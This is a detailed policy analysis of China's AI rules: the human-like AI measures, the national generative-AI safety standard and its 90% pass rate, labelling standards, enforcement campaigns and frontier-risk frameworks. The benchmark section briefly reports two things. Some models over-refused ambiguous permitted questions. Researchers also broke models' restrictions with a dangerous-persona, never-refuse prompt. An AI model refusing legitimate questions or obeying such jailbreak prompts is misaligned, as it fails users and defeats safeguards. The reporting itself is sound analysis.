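China's rules on human-like AI services add a trigger based on user numbers, which is much easier to apply. The rules cover AI companions and other services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to offer emotional interaction. Baker Botts' *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (2026) reported that the CAC's December 2025 draft required a security assessment when a service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Both numbers remain in Article 22 of the final measures, which five agencies issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July, according to a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa.

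Reaching either user threshold is enough to require an assessment. Providers must also carry one out when they launch a service or add human-like features to one, when new technology causes a major change, when security risks may affect national security or the public interest, and in other circumstances the authorities specify. They send the report to the provincial cyberspace office, which reviews such reports in writing every year. Since providers must already submit an assessment at launch, the user thresholds in effect require a second one once the service becomes popular. Article 22 doesn't specify whether a service that falls below a threshold and later passes it again needs a third assessment.

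The new trigger for major change, unlike the one in the 2018 regulations, doesn't require any effect on public opinion. A companion app that switched to a much more capable model could therefore need a new assessment even if its audience stayed the same. The assessment would focus on topics such as training data, how the service responds to users in crisis, how old its users are and how long they spend on it. These are relevant to emotional dependence, the danger the rules target, but would reveal little about whether the new model could help with a cyberattack.

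The final rules also cover fewer services than the draft did. The draft covered "emotional interaction", a term that Jia and Long (2026), also lawyers at Han Kun, thought might need clarifying. The final text requires the interaction to be continuous, and it excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research where they involve no such interaction. A companion app built on a small model will need a new assessment when it reaches 100,000 monthly users, but a work assistant built on China's most capable model can reach the same number without needing one under these rules. Provincial and national officials can order an assessment at any time, which might let them respond to a dangerous capability, but Article 22 limits this power to human-like services.

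## What the safety standard requires and how a model passes

The safety tests that a company reports in its filing come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025) covers training data, the model and the service built on it, and runs to more than forty pages in English. TC260 drafted the standard, and the State Administration for Market Regulation issued it with the national standards administration.

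### From recommendation to requirement

"GB" is short for *guobiao* (national standard), and the "T" marks a standard as recommended. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes the document as not legally binding. A company doesn't break the law just by ignoring it.

In practice, a company that wants to launch a public chatbot can hardly ignore the safety standard. The Interim Measures don't specify what a security assessment should cover. The standards committee, TC260, filled that gap in February 2024 with a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Companies were to assess themselves against it when they filed and submit the results. According to SESEC, the committee chose a technical document because companies urgently needed guidance on the Interim Measures, and a full standard would have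 required an open call for drafting organisations. The 2025 standard mostly repeats the 2024 document but has a higher status. According to its introduction, it supports filing, testing and evaluation for services that meet the public-opinion test.

The recommended standard gets most of its force from officials' power to withhold acceptance of a filing when they doubt a company's results. Recommended standards carry weight in other fields too. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* notes that regulators often use them as the technical benchmark for compliance with binding laws. Officials can also use the AI standard when they inspect services after launch.

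The 2024 document also set out how to write the report. A company marked each provision as met, not met or not applicable, and it could use a different safeguard if it proved that this worked as well. If it missed some provisions, it had to conclude that it met the requirements only in part. An in-house report normally needed signatures from the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the whole assessment and the person responsible for its legal side. The 2025 standard has no such instructions. Neither text settles whether a partial pass is enough for filing, so officials presumably decide that case by case.

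Many of the companies that have to pass the tests helped to write them. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax are among the drafting organisations, alongside CNCERT, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Alibaba Cloud and Baidu also worked on the 2024 document, but DeepSeek did not. The drafters knew what leading Chinese models could do, so it seems unlikely that they chose thresholds those models would fail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's text. In its introduction, CSET still found it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts were, because Chinese AI companies compete hard and replace their models quickly.

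### Training data

A company that wants to train a model on a large web forum must check a random sample of the forum's content before collecting any of it. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use any of the forum, even the harmless posts. It must check again after collection and apply the same limit. If the share stays within the limit, the company may use the forum, but it must still filter out the illegal and unhealthy posts before training.

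The 5% limit applies to each source separately, and a source can be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. A company also needs several sources for each language and each type of data, must keep records of what it collected, and must respect websites' instructions to crawlers. It needs consent or another legal basis to train on personal information. If it uses foreign data, it must combine them "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no number for this.

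Two companion standards that took effect on the same day give more detail. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) repeats the 5% limit and adds record-keeping rules. A company must keep the web address of each sample it takes from a website. If it trains on the output of another AI service, a common way to copy some of a stronger model's abilities, it must record the service's provider and version. The specification also recommends checking for poisoned data, which an attacker plants to make a model misbehave.

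The data specification requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type. Taken literally, this limits a company to 100 sources of Chinese text. A developer that collects text from across the web draws on far more websites than that, so it presumably treats a whole collection of websites as one source. This would make the 5% limit much weaker, because thousands of clean sites could offset a few very bad ones.

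The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) covers the people who label training data, their tools and the rules they follow. CSET, which translated a draft, noted that "safety" in the document includes physical safety and preventing disinformation, but also censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule. The main standard requires a company to train and test its annotators and to have a second person review every label meant to make the model safer.

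### The model and the service

The central requirement for the model is that at least 90% of its sampled outputs contain none of the 31 risks the standard lists. This share is the pass rate (合格率, also translated as "qualified rate"). It applies to the model's own output, before any filter removes or changes the text, so a finished chatbot with keyword blocking should let through less prohibited content than its model's pass rate suggests.

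The company must also treat output safety as one of the main measures of quality during training. It must audit its code, look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), watch for malicious inputs and keep its training computers separate from those that serve users. The requirement to look for backdoors is new since 2024.

The standard requires a company to assess its model again after an "important" update and keep a record. It doesn't define "important", but DeepSeek's move from V3 to R1 would surely count. However, the company does the assessment itself, and the standard does not require it to send the result to the CAC or wait for a reply before releasing the new version.

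The requirements for the service mostly resemble ordinary consumer protection. Users must be able to find out what the service is for, what its limits are and what personal information it collects. They must be able to stop the company from training on what they type, within four clicks if the control is a menu option. Parents must be able to limit a child's use. The company also needs a complaints channel and enough staff to monitor the service.

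The 2024 document required a company to act, for example by suspending the service, against a user who entered prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets the company set the number but requires it to publish the rule. It also adds a section on models that run on a phone or other device. These models need a built-in module that checks outputs against a keyword list and keeps a log.

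### The 31 risks

The list has five groups. The standard's assessment methods give some groups more test questions than others.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, gender, age or occupation | 50 |
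| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, damaging a reputation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure | 20 |

Much of this would look familiar to a content moderator in any country. The first group is the most distinctively Chinese, but even it includes terrorism and pornography alongside political offences. The drafters put the most weight on the first two groups, which account for 850 of the minimum 1,130 questions, or three-quarters. A company needs at least 50 questions on occupational discrimination but only 20 on endangering someone's physical or mental health.

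Four of the 31 items are catch-alls, such as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", so a tester could fail an answer that fits none of the specific items. None of the 31 explicitly mentions helping someone build weapons or break into computer networks, or a model escaping human control.

### What is required and what is for reference

Some of the standard's best-known numbers are requirements in the main text. Others are in Appendix B, which describes how to carry out an assessment and is marked as being for reference. The list of risks is in Appendix A, which is also for reference.

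| | Main text | Appendix B |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No source with more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content | At least 4,000 items checked by hand, 96% of them clean; at least 10% of all data checked by software, 98% clean |
| Keywords | Use keywords or similar tools to check what users enter | At least 10,000, updated weekly |
| Content of outputs | Pass rate of at least 90% | A bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly; at least 1,000 sampled for each check |
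| Forbidden questions | Refuse them | At least 500 in the bank, 300 sampled, at least 95% refused |
| Permitted questions | Answer them | At least 500 in the bank, 300 sampled, at most 5% refused |

In the 2024 document, all the test figures were in the main text, and the list of risks was binding. The percentages for refusals were requirements, while the sizes of the question banks were recommendations. The 2025 standard is therefore less strict about refusals on paper, but the change may matter little in practice. A company cannot work out its pass rate without the list in Appendix A, and the main text refers to Appendix B for the method. A company that chose another method would also have to persuade an official that its method was as good.

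To test outputs, a company first writes a question bank covering every language and every type of content the service can produce. It draws at least 1,000 questions at random, puts them to the model and has people mark the answers. It also runs a technical check on at least 1,000 questions, using software such as keyword matching or a classification model (a smaller AI system that sorts text into categories). The Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), specifies that the manual and technical checks must each reach 90%.

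The two refusal tests pull in opposite directions. A company could raise its pass rate by making the model refuse anything to do with politics, since an empty answer contains no prohibited content. The bank of permitted questions is there to prevent this. It has to include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, at least 20 on each topic, and the model may decline no more than 5% of those sampled. A general chatbot should therefore be able to explain how China's legislature works while refusing to help write a pamphlet against it. (A specialised model may leave out topics it doesn't deal with.)

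### What a 90% average can hide

The pass rate is a single average over all 31 risks, and the standard sets no minimum for any one of them. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes 50 on inciting separatism, a model that gives prohibited answers to all 50 but to no others has an expected pass rate of 97.5%. In the worst case, a random sample of 1,000 questions would include all 50, and the model would still pass with 95%.

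The same model could fail every question on three risks with 50 questions each and still have an expected score of 92.5%. If it failed every question on nine of the risks that need only 20 each, its expected score would be 91%. An average of this kind shows that a model usually avoids prohibited content, but not that it is safe on any particular risk. An insulting remark about old people lowers the average as much as praise for a terrorist attack.

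The test of forbidden questions has the same weakness. If the bank has the minimum 500 questions, with 20 on separatism, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 separatism questions. A model that answered all 12 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96%. The number of separatism questions varies from sample to sample, but the model would pass about 19 times in 20.

Officials who try the model themselves would very probably notice if it failed to object to separatism. They might be slower to notice a total failure on a risk that matters less to them, such as harm to someone's mental health.

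A second weakness is that a model just short of the 90% requirement can pass by chance, because the test uses a sample. A model that would give acceptable answers to 89% of a very large pool of questions would average 890 passes in a random sample of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11). It needs 900, about one standard deviation above its average, and has about a 17% chance of getting there.

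So a score of 90% is an estimate. A model slightly below the line can pass by luck, and a model with a true rate of 91% would fail about one time in eight. If the company used separate random samples for the manual and the technical check, and both methods judged answers correctly, a model with a true rate of 89% would pass both only about once in 35 attempts. But the standard doesn't require separate samples or limit the number of attempts. If the company drew four fresh samples for a single check, the same model would have a slightly better than even chance of reaching 90% at least once.

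The sampling problem is easier to fix than the averaging problem, and probably less serious. A larger sample would make the result depend less on chance, and a model at 89% differs little in practice from one at 90%. But a larger sample wouldn't catch the model that fails on separatism, because its true average is 97.5%. Catching it would require a separate threshold for each risk.

### How real models score

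Companies do not publish their self-assessments, but outside researchers have tried to measure the same thing. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, 11 of them from outside China, on 2,303 questions in Chinese. The team, computer scientists and lawyers at Tongji University in Shanghai, took 2,100 of the questions from a test suite by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, both of which helped draft the standard. They wrote the other 203, which are about China's constitution.

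Three AI models marked each answer independently, and the majority decided whether it complied with the rules and whether it was a refusal. The models used legal experts' corrections of some of their earlier mistakes as guidance. To check the method, three legal experts marked 249 answers, and the models agreed with the experts' majority on 98.8% of them.

That figure slightly overstates how well the method works, because most answers were harmless and a judge that approved everything would also have agreed most of the time. The share of violations found is a better measure. The judges together found 95.5%, while one judge working alone, without the experts' corrections, found only 59%. These percentages are rough, because they imply that the 249 answers contained only about 22 violations. Still, they suggest that a company relying on a single automatic judge for its technical check could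 miss many violations.

Five of the 11 foreign models, including models from the Claude and GPT series, reached the compliance threshold. The table shows the compliance rates that Cui and colleagues reported for ten of the models.

| Chinese models | Compliance rate | Foreign models | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 98.0% | Claude-4.5 | 98.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 96.8% | GPT-5.1 | 95.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6% | Gemma2-27B | 89.0% |
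| DeepSeek-7B | 86.4% | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 84.2% |
| Yi-34B | 73.2% | Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% |

The highest score in the table belongs to an American model whose developer does not offer it in China. American developers also train their models to avoid much of what the Chinese rules prohibit, such as hate speech or help with fraud. Chinese models still did better on average in all six categories, with the widest gap on core socialist values and the constitution and a narrower one on commercial violations.

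Some models scored high because they refused ambiguous questions that they could have answered. Such a model might pass the content test but fail the test of permitted questions.

The researchers also tried to bypass the models' restrictions by instructing them to adopt a dangerous persona and never refuse. The Chinese models' average compliance fell from 97.0% to 90.6%, and the foreign models' from 88.6% to 61.4%. A company's pass rate thus depends heavily on how its questions are worded. The standard requires companies to monitor for malicious inputs, but it does not specify what share of the 2,000-question bank must be adversarial, so two companies could both report 95% after tests of very different difficulty.

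These scores are not reliable predictions of which models would pass a filing. The study covers only Chinese text, while a filing covers every language and type of content in the service. It cites the 2024 document instead of the 2025 standard. The experts' agreement on what counted as a violation was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Most of the questions come from a public test suite, so developers may have trained their models on them, whereas the CAC keeps its own questions secret. The models tested were also not the newest, and one of the judges, GPT-5.4-nano, is from a later generation than GPT-5.1, which it marked.

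### The mandatory standard for labels

China has made a different AI standard mandatory, the one on labelling. Its number, GB 45438-2025, lacks the T that marks a recommended standard. The CAC released it with a set of labelling rules on 14 March 2025, as Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI Generated Content* (2025) reported, and both took effect on 1 September. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* describes the authority of mandatory standards as almost equal to that of laws and regulations. Article 11 of the rules, in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), explicitly requires companies to follow mandatory national standards when they label content.

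The rules require two kinds of label. Companies must add an explicit label, which people can see or hear, where AI content could mislead the public, such as in chatbot answers, cloned voices and realistic images. An implicit label is hidden in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the file.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) specifies how to label content. The label on an image must state that AI generated or synthesised it, in letters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side, which is 54 pixels for an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. A video must show the label at the start for at least two seconds. An audio file can carry either a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The metadata must include a field marked "AIGC" with the provider's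 name or code and a unique number for the content.

Online platforms must check for this field when someone uploads a file. If they find it, they must mark the post as AI-generated. If the field is missing but the user declares that AI made the content, they mark it as possibly AI-generated. If they only detect traces of AI, they mark it as suspected of being AI-generated.

A label is much easier to check than a model's behaviour. Anyone can measure the height of the letters or open the metadata, and the labelling standard makes no allowance for getting it right only 90% of the time. This may be partly why officials could make that standard mandatory, while the safety standard depends on question banks that each company writes for itself.

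Labels can still be lost, even though the requirements are clear. A screenshot of an image does not keep the original file's metadata. Digital watermarks, which are embedded in the content and so harder to lose, are optional. Users can also ask for content without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, but the company must then keep a log for at least six months. The rules prohibit malicious removal of labels, but a platform that receives an unlabelled file has to rely on the user's honesty or its own detection.

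Article 12 of the labelling rules requires companies to provide material about their labels when they file an algorithm or carry out a safety assessment. Correct labelling is also one of the recommended standard's checks on model output, and a company must satisfy all of those checks to comply with the standard. A model with a 99% pass rate would therefore still fail if its images lacked the required label.

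## How the rules are enforced

A company that breaks China's AI rules is more likely to face months of delay, removal from an app store or a temporary suspension of its service than a large fine.

### From withheld acceptance to fines

The regulator's earliest means of pressure on a company with its own public chatbot is to withhold acceptance of its filing. Officials don't have to prove or even name a violation to do this. The CAC could exert similar pressure before the Interim Measures were in force. In 2023, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, Chinese companies delayed releasing their chatbots for months while the CAC finalised the rules, and released a number of major products after the rules took effect in August. Reuters treats this as evidence that China can delay deployment when officials think governance has not caught up. But the circumstances were unusual, because the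 companies knew that rules were coming soon and probably preferred a short wait to launching a product they might have to withdraw.

Article 33 of the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms also lets the CAC revoke a filing that a company obtained by hiding facts or submitting false material.

Article 13 of the deep synthesis provisions requires app stores to check an app's security assessment and filing, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. Article 7 of the labelling rules also requires them to ask whether an app generates content and, if it does, to check the material on its labels. Phone makers run the main Android stores in China, so the CAC can reach most apps through a few companies.

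Article 19 of the Interim Measures, also translated as the *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2023), lets officials inspect a service once it is running and demand information. The provider must explain the source, size and types of its training data, how it labelled the data and how the algorithm works. It must also give inspectors technical and data support, and the inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. In principle, officials can learn much more this way than from a test account, because they can ask how the company built the model.

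If inspectors find a problem, they often start with a summons (约谈, *yuetan*), a meeting at which officials tell a company's managers what is wrong and what they expect. The Cybersecurity Law (originally Article 56) lets provincial and national authorities summon a network operator's legal representative or main manager when they find a fairly large security risk or after an incident. A summons is not a formal penalty, but officials usually publicise it. In June 2025 the Shanghai office summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, a companion-chat app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar content. Mondaq's *China's Key Developments in Artificial Intelligence Governance in 2025* reports that officials told the company to fix the app at once, improve its content review and get better at finding material harmful to minors.

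A correction order has a firmer legal basis. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, if no statute sets a penalty, officials can warn a provider, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the fault by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Article 21 of the deep synthesis provisions lets officials stop a service from updating its content or registering new users when they find a large information-security risk. Officials do not always follow these steps in order. Mondaq reports that in July 2024 the Chongqing office summoned the operators of two websites that offered generative AI without a security assessment or a filing, and told them to stop the service.

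Fines are the last step in enforcement, and under the AI rules they are small. Article 31 of the 2022 provisions sets a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000) for several violations, including failure to file, but only if the company refuses to correct the fault or the case is serious. The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures had a fine of the same size, but the final text dropped it and instead refers officials to the statutes, which allow much larger fines. The Personal Information Protection Law allows up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and regulators fined Didi 8 billion yuan for violating data law. Pi and colleagues add that in extreme cases, the people responsible for an unfiled service can face criminal liability.

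### What the amended Cybersecurity Law changed

The Interim Measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law, among other statutes, and the amended version of that law, in force since 1 January 2026, has much higher fines. Under the old Article 59, an ordinary network operator that neglected its cybersecurity duties faced a fine of at most 100,000 yuan. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that this is now Article 61 and that the maximum is 2 million yuan if the neglect has grave consequences, such as a large data leak. In such cases the minimum fine is 500,000 yuan, and the responsible person is fined between 50,000 and 200,000 yuan, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*.

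The highest fines are 10 million yuan for the business and 1 million yuan for the responsible person. Accounts differ on who can face them. The Library of Congress links the 10 million yuan fine to operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids. Greenberg Traurig says it can apply to any business whose conduct does extremely serious damage to cybersecurity, such as by causing an infrastructure system to lose its main function. The difference could matter to an AI company that does not operate critical infrastructure but sells its model to a power company.

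Article 61 punishes failures to protect a network. A chatbot company that leaks a million conversations could clearly face the new fines, but one whose chatbot gives a user a dangerous answer may not if its network was secure. The duties the article enforces include the multi-level protection scheme, under which operators grade their systems by importance and protect them accordingly. Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* reports that more than 200 AI services that police inspected in 2026 had failed to implement the scheme. These services are probably the most likely to be affected by the new fines.

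The amendment also added Article 20, which covers AI. Some members of the National People's Congress Standing Committee, local governments and members of the public had asked for the law to respond to AI's rapid development, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and oversight.

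Lawyers and analysts read this article of the Cybersecurity Law as adding no duty for companies. The newsletter AI Safety in China, published by the research group Concordia AI, explains that the article is in the law's second chapter, which lists what the state will do to support and promote cybersecurity. The article sets no requirements for developers and carries no penalty. Ruan likewise writes in *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* that the amendments left network operators' obligations unchanged and specified the penalties for breaching them.

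Article 20 may still help the CAC, whose rules need a basis in higher law. The CAC can now cite a statute that calls for monitoring and assessing AI risks. The article describes only the state's own tasks, so it is weak support for a demanding new duty, but it is more than was available when the Interim Measures were drafted.

### The 2025 campaign

Much of the visible enforcement happens through campaigns. The CAC names a problem, sets a period of months, and has local offices and platforms report results. In April 2025 it launched a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, which Mondaq describes as having two phases. In the first, which dealt with products and their makers, officials looked for models without a filing, prohibited functions, and tutorials or goods that helped people misuse AI. They also checked how companies managed training data, labelled content and protected users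 in areas such as medicine and finance. The second phase dealt with uses of AI, including rumours, pornography, impersonation and fake accounts used to sway opinion.

By 20 June, local offices had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one) and AI agents. They had also removed more than 960,000 items of content and shut down over 3,700 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025).

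The CAC's Shanghai office had 15 large platforms, including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and Pinduoduo, search for unfiled AI products and for tools that clone people's faces or voices without permission. By June the platforms had removed or blocked more than 820,000 items, penalised more than 1,400 accounts and taken more than 2,700 agents offline.

These totals probably can't be compared with the national figures from the same month. If they count the same things, Shanghai alone accounted for about 85% of the content removed nationwide and over three-quarters of the products. Some big platforms are based there, which could explain part of this, but Shanghai's figure also includes items that platforms blocked, while the national one, as Xinhua reports it, covers only removals.

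The Shanghai office went further that autumn. MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025) reports that the office had local app stores take down 54 apps and penalised three service sites that refused to change their practices. These figures are much smaller than 820,000 but more informative, because they count products that users could no longer get and companies that had resisted.

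### The main cases of 2026

ByteDance was the best-known company penalised in 2026. On 28 April the CAC announced that three of its products had not labelled AI content properly: the video editor Jianying, the companion app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. The local office summoned the platforms, ordered corrections, issued warnings and had the responsible staff disciplined, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地網信部門查處多款字節AI產品，涉未落實生成合成內容標識要求* (2026). The announced measures did not include a fine. A fine of 100,000 yuan would be negligible for a company of ByteDance's size, and public criticism and consequences for individual managers probably matter more.

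Two days later the CAC opened a new four-month campaign against AI-generated disinformation and what officials called "digital swill". Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that the campaign would also examine whether companies had filed their large models, how they reviewed safety and whether their training data were secure. The table gives the results the CAC announced for both years.

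| | Products | Items of content removed | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first phase | over 3,500 | over 960,000 | over 3,700 |
| 2026, first phase | over 14,000 | over 6 million | over 26,000 |
| 2026, second phase | over 2,400 websites and apps | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 |

The figures for the first phase of 2026 are in the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026), and those for the second are in Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The Chinese announcement in July described both products and accounts as 处置 (*chuzhi*, "dealt with"), which can mean anything from a warning to a permanent ban. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) used more definite English words, "removed" for products and "shut down" for accounts.

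Officials also had nine open-source datasets taken down in the first phase. People download datasets rather than use them as a service, so no filing procedure covers them, but the CAC acted on them anyway. Most of the company measures it praised concerned content, but it also praised MiniMax for starting to detect and block attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software.

Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) lists ten typical enforcement cases that the CAC published in September, two of which involved generative AI. A company in Sichuan ran a WeChat mini-program that could chat and make images. It had added no visible or hidden labels and had not carried out the required security assessment, so officials ordered it to take the mini-program offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites as "API relay stations", which passed users' questions to several companies' models.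 It had not carried out a security assessment either. The local office warned it, ordered corrections and had the people responsible disciplined.

Both cases rested partly on the 2018 regulations on security assessments, so officials evidently still enforce that older duty alongside filing. Six of the ten companies and institutions on the list received fines, for faults such as a hacked website, stolen files or the illegal collection of customers' facial data, but neither of the two AI companies did. The CAC chose these ten cases as examples, so they don't show how often it fines anyone. They are consistent with the rest of the record, though, in which officials deal with AI services mostly through orders and warnings.

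### The emergency response guide

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, issued a non-binding practice guideline in September 2025 on what providers of generative AI should do when something goes wrong. According to AI Safety in China, the guideline divides incidents into three broad types: harmful or illegal content, damage to data (such as leaks and poisoning), and attacks on the system itself. The first type includes a model sharing hacking techniques.

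A company grades an incident by how important the affected service or data are, how much business it loses and how much harm society suffers. There are four grades:

- especially major, such as large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security;
- major, such as a mass leak of sensitive personal data;
- significant;
- general.

An incident's grade helps determine whether the company must report it to the authorities. According to Mondaq, the company must immediately report an incident graded "significant" or higher if it happens five times within 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users or may have a bad influence on society. Incidents at this level include serious violations of core socialist values and large data leaks.

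The first two triggers are easy to apply. If a fault exposes the conversations of 12,000 users, the company can count them and knows that it must report. The third is so broad that it could make the other two unnecessary, since almost any significant incident might influence society badly. Only the third would cover a very dangerous answer given to a single user, and the company would have to judge for itself whether that answer met the trigger.

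Separate CAC measures issued the same month set a binding deadline for reporting cybersecurity incidents in general. Most network operators must report an incident of the "significant" grade or above to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure and central government bodies follow different rules.

The guide also covers the time before and after an incident. A provider should set up a response team, hold drills and monitor the model's inputs and outputs. When an incident occurs, it should contain the damage, if necessary by suspending the service or retraining the model, and then review what happened. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) still consider measures that reduce catastrophic risk during development underdeveloped. They compare those measures to fire-resistant buildings,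 and emergency measures like the ones in the guide to fire escapes.

### Where enforcement is strong and where it falls short

The check before launch is the strongest part of the system because officials don't have to find the company. A company that wants to serve the public comes to them with documents and test accounts, when it has most to lose from a delay. The weakness is the discretion this leaves to officials, who can hold back or approve a product without ever saying why. Unexplained approvals deserve more attention than they get, because the government has pushed since early 2026 to bring AI into every industry. An outsider who sees a new entry on the public list can't tell whether the model passed easily or an official decided not to press a doubt.

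Developers who skip the filing risk having their apps kept out of app stores. Huawei's store added a special check of filings and labels in 2026, and Xinhua reports that the stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo were rechecking apps they already listed. The rechecking suggests that unfiled apps had got through before. The stores control only apps, and the relay sites in Jiangsu were ordinary websites, so officials had to discover them some other way.

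Officials also stay in contact with companies after launch, so they can ask for a change in a meeting instead of starting a formal case. How well this works depends on the local office. Beijing had more than 200 filed models by January 2026, about 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). An official there will have seen far more models than one in a province with only a few.

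Enforcement methods also differ from place to place. In the first phase of the 2026 campaign, Beijing combined companies' own checks with patrols and technical screening, Zhejiang examined training data and models' filtering abilities, and Jiangsu opened a channel for complaints. Some variety is sensible because the provinces have different industries, but the differences also mean that a company's chance of being caught breaking the rules depends partly on where it is registered.

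Formal updates to filings still seem rare. The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice for September and October 2026 recorded changed information for only one of more than 1,200 filed services. Companies presumably changed many more products than that in those two months.

The 2026 police inspections of filed and registered services are the best evidence on whether officials can verify what companies tell them. The Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau found problems with the source, labelling or use of training data at more than 60% of the companies inspected. One leading developer had left the vetting and training of its outside data labellers entirely to suppliers and did not know how the suppliers did it. A developer could therefore have a filed service without knowing whether it met the safety standard's rules on labellers.

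Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* adds that some companies' written policies did not match what they did. The bureau warned that a policy will not count in an inspection if the company cannot prove it was carried out, and that it may be treated as evidence of negligence. Police may have picked companies they already suspected, so the share of all filed services with problems could be lower than 60%. Even so, the findings support the doubts of Pi and colleagues about whether officials can check all the material they receive. The inspections also show that a second agency can catch some problems that the filing process missed.

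Local subsidies give companies a reason to file besides the fear of being caught. Shenzhen offers 1 million yuan for a registered algorithm, ten times the maximum fine for failing to file under the 2022 provisions. For a small company, the subsidy may well be the stronger incentive. But a subsidy per filing rewards companies for filing, regardless of how safe their products are. It also gives local governments an interest in attracting filings that can conflict with enforcing the rules. Beijing's government advertises that it ranks first in the country for filed models, and a government competing for that ranking has little reason to want its own cyberspace office to be strict. The national CAC has the final say on full filings, which limits this problem, but local offices handle application registrations alone.

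The campaign totals are the weakest evidence that enforcement works. Platforms removed about six times as much content in the first phase of 2026 as in the first phase of 2025. Officials may have worked harder, people may have made more harmful content, or the CAC may have counted differently. The market also grew, with more than three times as many filed services in mid-2026 as at the end of 2024. To show that harm had fallen, the CAC would need a measure such as the share of unlabelled fakes in a random sample of videos before and after a campaign. Removal counts can even mislead, because a platform that installs a better detector will report more removals while its users see less harmful material.

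## How frontier risks entered Chinese standards and policy

Chinese standards drafters have written about AI-assisted weapons, deceptive models and loss of human control since at least February 2024. Nearly all of what they have written is advice, and a company can ignore most of it without breaking a rule or failing a test.

### Frameworks, standards and rules

A framework describes risks and suggests responses but imposes no requirements. A standard sets requirements that a tester can check, such as the 90% pass rate, but the law obliges companies to follow only mandatory standards. A rule, such as the Interim Measures, creates legal duties.

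| Text | Date | Kind | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Basic Safety Requirements*, technical document | February 2024 | Standard | Not law, but companies assessed themselves against it in order to file |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | Framework | None |
| AI Safety Standards System 1.0 | January 2025 | Framework (a plan for future standards) | None |
| GB/T 45654-2025, the current safety standard | April 2025 (in force from November) | Standard | Recommended, but the benchmark for filing |
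| Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Framework | None |
| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | Closest to a framework | Government policy, not a departmental rule |
| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Framework | None |
| Agent safety standard | In drafting since mid-2026 | Standard | Mandatory once issued |

None of these texts is a rule, though the agent safety standard would come closest.

### The 2024 passage on long-term risks

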